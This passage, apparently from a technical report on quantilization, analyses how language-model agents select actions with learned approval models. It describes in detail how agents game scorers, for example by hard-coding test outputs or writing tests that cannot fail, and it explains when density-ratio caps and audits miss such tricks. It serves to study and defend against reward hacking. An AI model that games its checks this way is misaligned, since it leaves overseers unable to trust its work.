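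This is the most direct answer to the objection that the quantile is arbitrary, because the scorer's quality determines the degree of optimization. But the bounds can be loose. For a classifier of handwritten digits, one theoretical bound allowed an error of about 16 per cent when the estimated error was 1.8 per cent. Overstating k ninefold would make q three times too large, which is a tolerable loss.

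More seriously, a generalization bound assumes new cases resemble the tested ones, so it offers little assurance about the unfamiliar histories that the agent's own selections lead to. The proposal's toy example also used an invented bound and a tiny set of policies, and computing the best worst case for a language model would be far harder.

### Measuring where quality peaks

Developers can also tune q by lowering it until true quality stops improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for best-of-N, which draws N answers and takes the highest-scored, and for two softer variants. It defines the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls, even though the score and the KL divergence from the base keep rising. In the debugging step, a quantilizer reaches its hacking threshold at q = 0.06.

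Their main theorem is that as the selection pressure rises, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It may therefore keep improving, keep declining, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. If the theorem held in general, developers could stop at the first decline without missing a higher peak.

As stated, the theorem is too broad, because it allows any bounded, non-negative true reward. For example, let u be an answer's score percentile, from 0 to 1, and let its true reward be u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³. The average true reward under best-of-N rises until N is 2, falls until N is 10, and rises again. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more careful version in *Whether or Where?*: the best-of-N curve can't have more turning points than the curve of true reward against score percentile. So stopping at the first decline is safe if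 true reward rises with the score up to some point and falls after it.

HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, needs a one-time sample of answers, each with a score and a trusted rating. It converts the scores to percentiles and calculates how the average true reward would change with the setting. It then solves for the setting where a small change makes no difference to that average. In one of the softer variants, which favors high scores without always taking the highest, this is where the selected answers' true rewards and percentiles stop being correlated.

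By the same reasoning, lowering a quantilizer's q helps as long as the trusted judge rates the actions at the cut-off below the average of those above it. In the debugging step, the action at the cut-off when q is 0.1 is adding a test. Its true approval is 0.85, below the average of 0.88, so q should be lower. Just below 0.06, the action at the cut-off is the patch, whose true approval of 0.90 is slightly better than the average, so q should fall no further.

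Khalaf and colleagues first tested their method on 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt, making the score misleading only among the top-scored answers. When the misleading scores were confined to the top 5 per cent, tuned soft selection earned about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, from roughly 50 samples upwards. In a second, more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where hacking appeared, tuning found the peak in true reward and avoided the decline that followed. Where the score always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting ignored the score and followed the base model.

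The trusted ratings are essential because the approval model's scores can't show where the peak is. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true quality may start to decline before the measured score stops improving. In a grid world from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, the quantilising agent and an ordinary learning agent converged to similar displayed rewards, but the quantilising agent's true reward was much higher.

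Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers of known correctness per prompt. For six of the models, the top-scoring eighth of programs on the coding task was correct less often than the average program, so a quantilizer with a q of 0.125 would have done worse with those models than the base did alone. None of the other four tasks had this problem. They also chose a limit on N using half the data and checked it on the other half. For the six models that failed on coding, the limit raised the share of correct programs by about 9 percentage points, though the gain was statistically significant for only four of them. The models scored finished programs rather than single tool calls, but failures in six of 13 are still a strong reason to test a reward model before using it to select actions.

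The fraction that maximizes average quality may still be unsafe. In the debugging step, quality is highest when q is 0.06, where the agent games once in 600 steps. Over 200 such steps, that is 0.33 expected gaming actions, more than six times the earlier budget of 0.05. Gaming this rare barely changes average quality, and a judge would need to label about a million actions to measure a pass rate near one half to within 0.001. Developers should therefore use the larger of the fraction from the risk budget and the fraction at the peak, because going below the first makes the agent too dangerous and going below the second also makes it worse at its work.

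Tuning by measurement is most vulnerable to the MONA paper's objection when no overseer can detect the hack, which is also the case the paper is most concerned with. If the trusted judge also gives hard-coding a score of 0.99, measured quality in the debugging step keeps rising as q falls, until q reaches 0.0001 and the agent only hard-codes.

The best setting measured on one task may not be the best on others either. In the same grid world, the threshold that earned the most true reward depended on whether there were one, two or four goal tiles. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that control robots. It tested four degrees of soft selection among 75 candidate actions, and none was best on both performance measures for every type of scoring error.

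None of the three methods resolves the objection about the base distribution either, because developers have to measure p, k or the quality curve again for each new base or kind of task. Quantilization therefore has a tuning problem, but developers can handle part of it with ordinary testing wherever they have a judge they trust.

### Cutting off the highest scores

Discarding the top of the ranking removes any tricks that cluster there and raises the largest density ratio only slightly. Suppose the agent drops the top 1 per cent of the ranking, measured by base probability, and keeps the rest of the top 10 per cent. The remaining actions hold 9 per cent of the base probability, so the largest density ratio rises from 10 to 1/0.09, or about 11.1. The average percentile falls only from 95 to 94.5.

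Trimming the top 1 per cent of actions can improve safety much more than it can reduce it. If all the gaming actions are in that 1 per cent, trimming removes them and the agent's gaming rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to zero. If they are all in the rest of the top tenth, the rate rises to 1 in 900, and the bound for a 200-step episode goes from 0.2 to 0.22. When all gaming actions are in the top tenth, trimming helps if more than a tenth of their probability is in the top 1 per cent, which means that gaming is denser there than in the rest of the top tenth.

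Trimming reduces the agent's usefulness more in some steps than in others. In the debugging step, the agent patches the function 56 per cent of the time with trimming and 60 per cent without it. But if the only correct repair has a base probability of 0.5 per cent and the approval model rightly ranks it first, the trimmed agent will never make it. Trimming is therefore a poor choice for steps that need an unusual idea.

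Testing is needed to tell whether to discard the top-scored actions, and the answer can change with the approval model's input. Gui and colleagues had a reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model was given both the question and the answer, the top-scored 1 per cent of answers were correct 5 percentage points more often than average. When it was given only the answer, they were correct 3 points less often than average. Discarding them would therefore have lowered the accuracy of the remaining answers in the first case and raised it in the second. The researchers caution that the change in formatting may have contributed to the difference.

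A gentler alternative is to cap the scores, so that everything above some level counts as equally good. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested this on a method that uses a reward model to steer a language model token by token. With strong steering and no cap, the average reward rose, but the answers' win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40 per cent. A tight enough cap on the reward per token prevented this drop.

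Capping a quantilizer's scores in effect sets a minimum fraction, as long as the agent chooses among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. If the developers cap the scores in the debugging step at 0.85, hard-coding, patching and adding a test all tie. Together they make up 10 per cent of the base probability, so even with a q of 0.001 the agent games the score only once in 1,000 steps, compared with once in ten without the cap. The patch also loses its advantage over adding a test, so the developers should set the cap at a score the overseer would consider good enough. The cap is safest where they know that at least one honest action reaches it, because similar honest actions will probably reach it too, which keeps the share of tricks among the tied actions small.

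## Approximating the rule in a language-model agent

An exact quantilizer needs the probability and score of every call the base model might make. A language model can't list all of those calls, but it can produce as many samples as the developers will pay for. At each step, the agent can therefore do the following:

1. Draw N calls separately from the base model, all from the same history.
2. Have the approval model score each one.
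3. Pick one of the k best-scored draws at random, with equal chances, and execute it.

With N = 100 and k = 10, this approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.1. A call that the base model makes often will appear in many of the draws, so giving each kept draw an equal chance roughly preserves the base model's proportions among the kept calls.

### Why the cap holds for any number of draws

The density ratio never exceeds N/k, even when N is small. Each draw is call a with probability b(a). Whatever the draws turn out to be, step 3 picks any particular one with probability 1/k or zero. The chance that a given draw is call a and that the agent picks it is therefore at most b(a)/k. Adding this up over the N draws gives

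Q(a) ≤ N × b(a)/k

All the earlier limits then apply with N/k in place of 1/q. For the coding agent, if N/k is 10, the expected number of gaming actions in 200 steps is again at most 0.2. Under the risk budget that gave a q of 0.4, the agent can choose from the top 4 of 10 samples, and the mean percentile is 77 instead of 80.

The proof doesn't use the scores or require the draws to be independent, as long as each one separately follows the base distribution. A weaker version covers any method that executes one of N draws, however it chooses among them. The density ratio is then at most N, because the agent can't execute a call that isn't among the draws.

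### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is the case where k is 1. Its density ratio is at most N, so best-of-10 has the same cap as the 0.1-quantilizer. It does worse under that cap because its ten draws all miss the top tenth of the base distribution 35 per cent of the time. In the earlier debugging step, best-of-10 therefore reruns the failing test 35 per cent of the time. Choosing from the top 10 of 100 draws reruns it 12 per cent of the time, and the exact quantilizer never does.

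The table compares several rules over a 200-step episode. If no two calls have the same score, the mean percentile of the top k of N calls is (N − (k − 1)/2)/(N + 1).

| Rule | Density ratio, at most | Mean percentile | Mean score in debugging step | Expected gaming actions, at most | Proposals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 90.9 | 0.82 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Top 2 of 20 | 10 | 92.9 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 4,000 |
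| Top 10 of 100 | 10 | 94.6 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| Exact, q = 0.1 | 10 | 95 | 0.88 | 0.2 | – |
| Best of 19 | 19 | 95 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 3,800 |

Best-of-N can match the exact quantilizer's mean percentile with 19 draws, but this nearly doubles the ceiling on gaming. Sampling from the top 10 of 100 draws reaches almost the same mean percentile without raising the ceiling, but takes about five times as many draws.

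KL divergence from the base is a misleading way to compare these methods. It is ln(10) − 0.9, or 1.40 nats, for best-of-10, about 2.0 for the top 10 of 100, and 2.30 for the exact quantilizer. Best-of-10 therefore appears much closer to the base than the other two, but all three make a rare, top-scored gaming call about ten times as likely as the base does.

The approval model also has to score every proposal. Best-of-10 takes 2,000 base-model calls and 2,000 approval-model calls per episode, and the top 10 of 100 takes 20,000 of each, compared with 200 base-model calls for an agent that makes no selection. Compute grows less than the number of calls, because all the draws at a step share one history. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, point out that reading a long history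 uses most of the compute in running an agent, while extra candidates only add to the text it writes. The agent can generate its candidates in parallel, though it has to wait for the longest one.

The uneven risk budget described earlier also saves money. If the agent picks at random from the top 6 of 96 proposals at each of its 20 important steps, and generates only one proposal at each of the other 180, it needs 2,100 proposals. Best-of-10 at every step needs 2,000.

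### A fixed score threshold

Developers might prefer the agent to keep drawing calls until one scores at least, say, 0.8. With any fixed minimum score, the density ratio depends on the fraction of calls that pass, and it reaches 1,000 at a step where only 1 in 1,000 passes.

Limiting the number of draws to N prevents this. If a share s of the base distribution passes, the density ratio of each passing call is

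1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)/s

which can't exceed N. It is also the average number of draws the agent makes at that step, so logs that show many draws are a sign of strong selection.

The agent then needs a rule for what to do when no draw passes. If it keeps drawing, the cap no longer holds. If it takes the best call it has seen, the cap of N still holds, but the call is below the standard. Stopping or asking a person for help preserves both the cap and the standard, but interrupts the task. At steps where one call in ten passes, an agent limited to 10 draws would ask for help 35 per cent of the time. An agent limited to 30 draws would ask 4 per cent of the time, which is still about eight times in a 200-step episode. At a step where only 1 call in 1,000 passes, the 30-draw agent would ask 97 per cent of the time, and its density ratio would stay just under 30.

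The agent can also set a threshold from a first batch of draws. For example, it draws 100 calls, notes the tenth-best score, and then draws new calls until one reaches that score. The highest density ratio then averages 100/9, or about 11.1. If the threshold is instead the best score in the first batch, the average number of further draws is infinite, so this version also needs a limit on draws.

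### What breaks the guarantee

The cap is relative to the distribution that the draws actually come from. Several ordinary engineering choices change that distribution, often without anyone noticing.

One way to approximate the rule is to ask the model for ten different options in a single prompt. This takes less compute than ten separate draws, but the model sees the earlier options as it writes and has been told to make each one different, so the later options tend towards calls it would seldom make. The debugging step has only five possible calls. A request for five different ones would always produce the hard-coding call, and taking the top-scored option would execute it every time. Its density ratio would be 10,000, whereas five separate draws would have kept it to 5. Developers who want to use lists have to treat the list as a new base and measure how often any of its options games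 the approver.

Changing the temperature has a similar effect. Temperature is a setting that makes a language model's choices more varied as it increases. If it acted on whole calls, raising it from 1 to 1.5 would make hard-coding about 15 times as likely in the debugging step, before any selection. But it acts on each token, so its effect on a whole call is harder to predict. Lowering the temperature usually makes rare tricks rarer, but it also makes the most common proposal even more likely, which is bad in a history where that proposal is a trick.

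Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each point and rescales the rest. Keeping 95 per cent of the probability can raise a token's probability by a factor of up to 1/0.95, which could compound to a factor of up to 13 over a 50-token call. Nucleus sampling could also rule out a trick that needs even one unlikely token. Developers should therefore estimate p with the same temperature and truncation that the agent will use.

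Redrawing malformed calls is a milder case. If a fifth of the draws are malformed and the agent replaces them, every valid call becomes 1.25 times as likely, so a cap of 10 becomes 12.5. The agent can avoid this increase by leaving the malformed calls in the batch, where the approval model will score them low.

Merging near-duplicate calls can raise the chance of selecting a bad one. Suppose 99 of 100 draws rerun the failing test and the last one hard-codes the outputs. If the hard-coding call is among the top 10, a random pick from those 10 selects it one time in ten. If the developers merge the duplicates first, a random pick from the two remaining calls selects it half the time. Drawing replacements until there are 100 distinct calls would be worse, because it puts no limit on the number of draws. Developers can safely reduce scoring by scoring each distinct call once and keeping all its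 copies in the batch. In the debugging step, this cuts the number of calls to score from 100 to at most five.

If a fixed random seed makes all the draws identical, the cap survives, but the agent has nothing to choose from.

### Why best-of-N gets worse when N is large

Best-of-N has only one setting, N, so using more compute also loosens its cap. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze how this affects the quality of a model's answer to a single prompt. They measure a reward model's error by ε, its root-mean-square error on the base model's own answers.

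Huang and colleagues' results depend on coverage, which describes how readily the base model produces good answers. Its measure, C, is the density ratio of a rule that gives good answers, averaged over the answers the rule chooses. A small C means that the base model produces those answers fairly often. For an exact quantilizer, C is 1/q. They prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall from the good rule smaller than a constant times ε√C. So a poor base model limits what any selection method can achieve, however many samples it draws.

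The paper's bound on the shortfall of best-of-N has two parts. The first is roughly proportional to C/N and shrinks because more draws are likelier to include a good answer. The second, ε√N, follows from the density-ratio cap, since the average squared error can't grow more than N-fold if no answer becomes more than N times as likely. With an ε of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second part is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000, where the bound guarantees nothing. The paper also constructs cases where the shortfall does grow this way.

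Even with the best N, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-N, ten times the 0.001 an ideal method could reach. The gap disappears if the good rule has a low maximum density ratio as well as a low average. Best-of-N with N somewhat above that maximum then does about as well as any method. A quantilizer meets this condition, so if developers are satisfied with what a 0.1-quantilizer would choose, a few dozen draws should be enough.

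Huang and colleagues propose a replacement that they call InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets how cautious the method is and λ is a cut-off. The algorithm draws N answers and calculates the λ at which the average weight is 1. It then draws again, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it has accepted none after N draws, it returns one further draw as it comes. A larger N makes this a more accurate version of the same rule, with no increase in selection pressure, because β alone controls that.

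The weight is the answer's density ratio. A quantilizer gives the same ratio to every answer above its cut-off, while this method increases the ratio linearly with the score. In the debugging step with β at 0.01, this method patches the function 72 per cent of the time and hard-codes the outputs 0.2 per cent of the time, twice as often as the 0.1-quantilizer. If the approval model's error grows until hard-coding scores 1.5, the hard-coding rate rises to 0.7 per cent. In the same situation, the rate was 99.5 per cent for the KL-penalized optimizer described earlier and remained 0.1 per cent for the quantilizer.

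Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, competition mathematics and science questions, using four reward models and up to 8,192 draws. With the smallest reward model and Phi-3-Mini as the base, best-of-N lowered accuracy on the school problems by 5.6 per cent relative to no selection. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13 per cent, with best-of-N slightly ahead. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the pessimistic method had the advantage of using the best β for each task. The results are good evidence that the pessimistic method avoids the collapse at large N, but much weaker evidence that it gives better answers than a well-tuned best-of-N.

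### Marking down unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes this method as too conservative because it penalizes every departure from the base distribution equally, including real improvements. It instead proposes correcting the scores with a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so the agent subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score before choosing the best of N.

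The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 and the mostly non-mathematical BigBench-Hard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
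| Reward model with caution | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

Caution removes most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two unfamiliar tasks, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and take the most typical-looking answer, which reflects poorly on that reward model. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and caution moved it to 996th place. For another question, the answer selected using caution was short, correct and in the required format.

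The larger networks reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but were worse at detecting unusual answers, apparently because they could reproduce the features of those answers too.

Caution is easy to add to a quantilized agent, because it changes only the scores and the cap of N/k holds for any scores. It would help most against tricks that look strange to the approval model. It could miss hard-coded outputs in a tidy diff, which may look typical, and penalize a correct but unusual repair. In an unfamiliar repository, every proposal may look similarly strange, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking.

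### Training instead of sampling

Scoring 100 proposals at every step takes a lot of compute, so developers may want to use distillation to train a model that makes the selected calls directly. They could run the top-10-of-100 agent for 250 episodes, collect its 50,000 selected calls, and train the base model to imitate them. This requires generating 5 million proposals once, and afterwards the model generates 200 calls per episode instead of 20,000.

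The trained model has no cap on its density ratio. Suppose gaming makes up 1 in 1,000 of the selected calls, which is the expected ceiling, but 1 in 100 of the trained model's calls. If the model keeps all other calls in the right proportions, its training loss is 0.007 nats per call above the minimum, or about 0.0001 nats per token for a 50-token call. Nobody would notice this in a training curve. Imitation training mainly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what it should copy, so giving slightly too much to something rare barely raises the loss.

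The approval model can also no longer rank a trick low when the agent meets an unfamiliar history, and each further round of selection and training multiplies the permitted ratio again. But the developers can examine the data before any of it takes effect. At most about 50 of 50,000 selected calls should be gaming ones, and if an expert finds and deletes them, the trained model will be safer than the sampler it copies.

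KL-regularized training on the approval model's scores is the more common shortcut, and it also needs only one base-model call per step after training. To keep the benefit of MONA, developers must credit each score only to the call being scored. The main drawback is again the loss of the quantilizer's cap on the density ratio. For scores between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.05, the worst-case ratio is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Huang and colleagues note that imitating such a policy by rejection sampling could take a similar number of draws. Training doesn't need those draws, so it also removes the limit that a small number of draws would place on optimization.

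Developers can reduce this problem by training on each call's percentile among the base model's proposals for the same history instead of its raw score. The ideal policy's density ratio is then at most about 1/β. With a β of 0.1, the cap is about 10 and the mean percentile is 90. However, a trained policy only approximates the ideal one, and again nothing enforces the cap on rare calls.

Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson method gets nearly the same behavior without training. It takes the best of a random number of draws, equal to one plus a Poisson-distributed number. For evenly spread scores such as percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. With ten draws on average, the density ratio is at most 10 and the mean percentile is 90.1. Plain best-of-10 uses as many draws on average and has the same cap, but its mean percentile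 is slightly higher, at 90.9, so a developer who cares about the cap has little reason to prefer Best-of-Poisson.

When training and sampling both raise an action's probability, the ratios multiply. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trains an agent by reinforcement learning against a learned model that scores each turn, while limiting how far the agent shifts, and then uses the same model for best-of-N sampling when the agent runs. Sampling can make an action at most N times as likely as it was under the trained agent, but that agent may already game the scorer more often than the original base did.

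### Step-by-step selection in working agents

In several recent studies, a learned model chooses among candidate actions at each step of an agent's task. None of the studies tests quantilization itself, but they show how much such selection can help and how strongly developers apply it in practice.

Zainullina and colleagues trained a critic on 80,000 successful and failed episodes to predict whether a software agent would solve its problem. At each step, their agent drew four candidate actions and took the one the critic rated highest. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, this raised the success rate of an agent built on a Qwen model from 22.8 to 32.4 per cent. An agent built on GPT-4o improved from 22.0 to 29.2 per cent, although none of the critic's training episodes came from that model.

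The gains stopped growing at eight candidates, which the researchers attribute to the critic's limits. They also saw signs of gaming, as the critic gave failed episodes higher average ratings when selection was switched on. They expect a robust critic to need repeated retraining on the misleading episodes that selection finds.

This critic learned from final outcomes, which MONA warns against. The experiment still supports MONA's claim that a scorer needs foresight. The success rate rose as the researchers made the critic give more weight to distant results, and they found that this kept the agent from skipping steps such as reproducing the bug or running tests.

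In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf language model instead of a trained critic. At every turn, the model selected from a list the candidate it rated most likely to make real progress. The researchers ran two agents four times each on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which an agent solves by typing commands.

| Agent's model | No selection | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
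|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

The models generated between 3.6 and 8.7 times as many tokens per attempt as the agent alone. The increase would have been larger, but selection also shortened the episodes by about 40 per cent with four candidates and 50 per cent with eight.

Shorter episodes also help with the additive bound. With four candidates, the density ratio at each turn is at most 4, but K2-Horizon's average episode fell from 69.5 turns to about 41, so the limit on gaming per episode rises only 2.4-fold if p stays the same. However, the episodes were shorter partly because the selecting models preferred long calls that chained several commands together. This could raise p, since a call that does more offers more opportunity for a trick.

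Two other papers vary how the agent uses the scores. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores several candidates against a rubric and can sample among them with probabilities that favor higher scores. This comes closest to quantilizing, since the choice is random and a single setting adjusts the agent from ordinary sampling to strong selection. But in its fastest mode, it executes only the most promising action. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses beam search, which keeps several of the best-scored candidates and extends each one. That suits a sandbox better than a live system, where the agent can't try several continuations.

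These methods all select from a few candidates, so the density-ratio caps are low, typically 4 or 8 per step. The base rates are a greater worry. Bhandari and colleagues had a language model look for bad habits in episodes from 36 of the harder tasks. Without selection, it flagged tests that could not fail in 18 per cent of K2-Horizon's episodes and 58 per cent of Qwen3.6's. Such a test isn't always an attempt to game anyone, but it would count as gaming whenever it fooled an approval model. Qwen3.6's episodes averaged 65 turns, so its rate was at least one such test in about 110 turns, roughly 90 times the ceiling in the running example. Selection lowered the figure for Qwen3.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points and made no clear difference for K2-Horizon. A cap of 4 would have allowed these tests to become four times as common per turn, so the improvement came entirely from the selecting model's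 ability to recognize them.

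## Checking whether it works and recognising failure

The proofs limit how much harm a quantilizer can add, but they don't guarantee that it will do better than its base model. The most direct evidence on whether it does comes from experiments Carey published in 2019 alongside his theorems. The experiments used two simulated control tasks and a video game, not language models, and the results were mixed.

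### Carey's three tasks

Carey took three standard environments for reinforcement learning and gave the agent a faulty reward, or proxy, in each.

| Task | Proxy reward | True performance | Human episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each time step | −1 for every time step before the finish | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | 1 plus the distance moved forward, per time step | 3,835 |
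| Video Pinball | In-game score | Score minus a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

He ranked the human episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to copy the actions in them. The methods section gives fractions from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The baselines were a network that copied all the human episodes and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The plots cover five random seeds.

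The maximizers earned a high proxy reward and a low true one in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every task, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly beat imitation. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, which ignores the proxy. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore overstated.

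Carey's theorems give quantilizers a useful guarantee only if the unseen part of the reward has an upper limit, and only Video Pinball meets that condition. The guarantee limits large losses, but whether selection helps depends on how sensibly the proxy ranks ordinary episodes. In Hopper it ranked them sensibly, because the human episodes with more forward lean also tended to have higher true performance. In Mountain Car, the proxy adds up the car's position over time, so a slow episode that lingers on the right may score higher than one that finishes quickly.

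Carey gives two other reasons why practice may depart from theory. The quantilizers had only a sample of human episodes to learn from, and the networks only approximated the distribution they were copying. Both problems probably get worse as q falls. One per cent of the episodes is only about 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

The Hopper agent also broke the cap on the density ratio. Human players could push each of three joints forwards, backwards or not at all, recorded as 1, −1 and 0. The trained agent applied the average of its predicted pushes, which might be 0.3, a push no human player could make. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the agent that produced the paper's best result.

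For an agent supervised step by step, the biggest limitation of Carey's experiments is that he ranked whole episodes. In his formal set-up, an "action" is an entire policy, so the factor of 1/q applies once per episode, and the experiments don't test the additive bound of Tp/q. They also don't test a learned approval model, because the scores came from fixed formulas.

### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have published a test of quantilizing an agent's individual actions since then. The closest is the robot experiment in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. At each decision, a fixed policy proposes up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best score. The researchers added errors to the simulator and ran 60 tasks ten times each.

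Without selection, the robot completed its task safely in 43.8 per cent of episodes. Choosing among 75 candidates raised this to 47.0 per cent with the faulty simulators and 49.8 per cent with an accurate one, so selection helped slightly on average even when the simulators were faulty. But having more candidates also led to more choices that were wrongly predicted to be safe. The researchers tested a rule on saved decisions that discards every movement with a predicted safety violation and takes the best of the rest. With noise in the predicted object positions, the rule chose an unsafe movement that looked safe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. These errors increased 1.7-fold while the cap on the density ratio rose fifteenfold, so the cap can greatly overstate the risk from a scorer whose errors are not concentrated among the candidates it scores highest.

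The paper's soft selection is closer to quantilizing. Its best setting raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent for one kind of error in simulated motion and from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent for the other. With 600 episodes per setting, each gain is about 1.5 standard errors, so this is weak evidence that softer selection helps.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N whose performance provably does not decay as N grows. Its penalty applies only to probability above M times the base probability, so a quantilizer with q = 1/M would incur no penalty.

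Sriraman and Block judge a scorer by how often it misorders two typical answers from the base. This measure suits quantilizers, which also use only the ranking, but rare tricks hardly affect it. If 1 in 10,000 base proposals games the approver, only about 2 pairs in 10,000 contain such a proposal. An approval model could rank every one of these proposals first and still order 99.98 per cent of pairs correctly.

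### Measuring enrichment

Developers therefore need to look for gaming directly. Enrichment, the rate of gaming among selected actions divided by its rate among base actions, shows whether the approval model favors gaming or filters it out. Developers can measure it by extending the earlier method for estimating p:

1. Stop the quantilized agent at random steps and draw a fresh base proposal each time, as before.
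2. At some of the stops, also record the action that the quantilizer selects.
3. Shuffle the base and selected actions together. Have a judge stronger than the approval model label each one as gaming or not, without seeing its score or which group it came from.
4. Calculate the rate of gaming in each group and divide the selected rate by the base rate.

Suppose the judge finds 8 gaming actions among 2,000 base proposals and 15 among 500 selected actions. The rates are 0.4 and 3 per cent, so the enrichment is 7.5. At q = 0.1 the maximum is 10, so selection with this approval model raises the rate of gaming nearly as much as the rule allows. An enrichment of 1 would mean selection leaves the rate unchanged, and a value below 1 would mean the approval model filters gaming out. A value clearly above 10 would mean the agent isn't sampling as its developers intended.

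With so few gaming actions, the estimate is uncertain. To get an approximate 95 per cent interval, divide and multiply the enrichment by

exp(1.96 × √(1/8 + 1/15)) ≈ 2.4

This gives a range of about 3.2 to 17.7, and the cap rules out anything above 10. The developers can be confident that the approval model favors gaming, but they can't tell whether it triples the rate or multiplies it by ten. Wilson intervals, which suit small counts, put the base rate between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent and the selected rate between 1.8 and 4.9 per cent.

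The rate of gaming among selected actions matters more for estimating risk than its ratio to the base rate. At 3 per cent per step, a 200-step episode would contain six gaming actions on average. The base in this example games far more often than the one in the running example. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the same enrichment, the developers would need about 80,000 base proposals and 20,000 selected actions to expect the same counts.

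They can get a second estimate from the base proposals alone. For an exact quantilizer, and ignoring ties at the cut-off,

enrichment = (share of gaming proposals above the cut-off)/q

If 6 of the 8 gaming proposals rank in the top tenth for their histories, the estimate is 0.75/0.1, or 7.5 again. A large disagreement between the two estimates would suggest a bug in the sampling. When the base model rarely games, developers can write 100 tricks by hand and count how many rank above the cut-off. However, the approval model may detect handwritten tricks more easily than those the base model would produce.

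The judge's errors also affect the measured enrichment. If it wrongly flags 1 honest action in 1,000, false alarms account for about 2 of the 8 base cases but only about 0.5 of the 15 selected cases, and the true enrichment is nearer 9.7. Missed gaming leaves the ratio unchanged if the judge misses the same share in both groups. A judge that learned from the same ratings as the approval model is especially misleading because it tends to miss the tricks that score well, which makes the enrichment look low.

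Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show what a similar audit can reveal before any optimization. They trained a student model to answer mathematics problems with text to which a teacher model assigns high probability. Before training, they ranked the student's answers by the teacher's score and divided them into ten groups. With one teacher, the higher-scored groups contained more correct answers and shorter ones, while with another they contained more overlong, repetitive answers.

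Training with the second teacher raised the share of severely repetitive answers from 4.2 to 38 per cent, and the share that reached the length limit from 4.1 to 99.4 per cent. A 0.1-quantilizer choosing among the original student's answers could have raised the share reaching the limit to at most 41 per cent. The failure did not show in the training curves, which converged as smoothly as with the first teacher. The second teacher rarely wrote such answers itself, so a model's good behavior is poor evidence that it can judge answers well.

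### Failures that enrichment can miss

Enrichment can look harmless if gaming is already common in the base. Suppose 30 per cent of base proposals and 60 per cent of selected actions game the approver. The enrichment is only 2, and it could not exceed 3.3 even if every selected action gamed the approver. The warning sign here is the high base rate, so an audit should always report the rate of gaming among both base proposals and selected actions.

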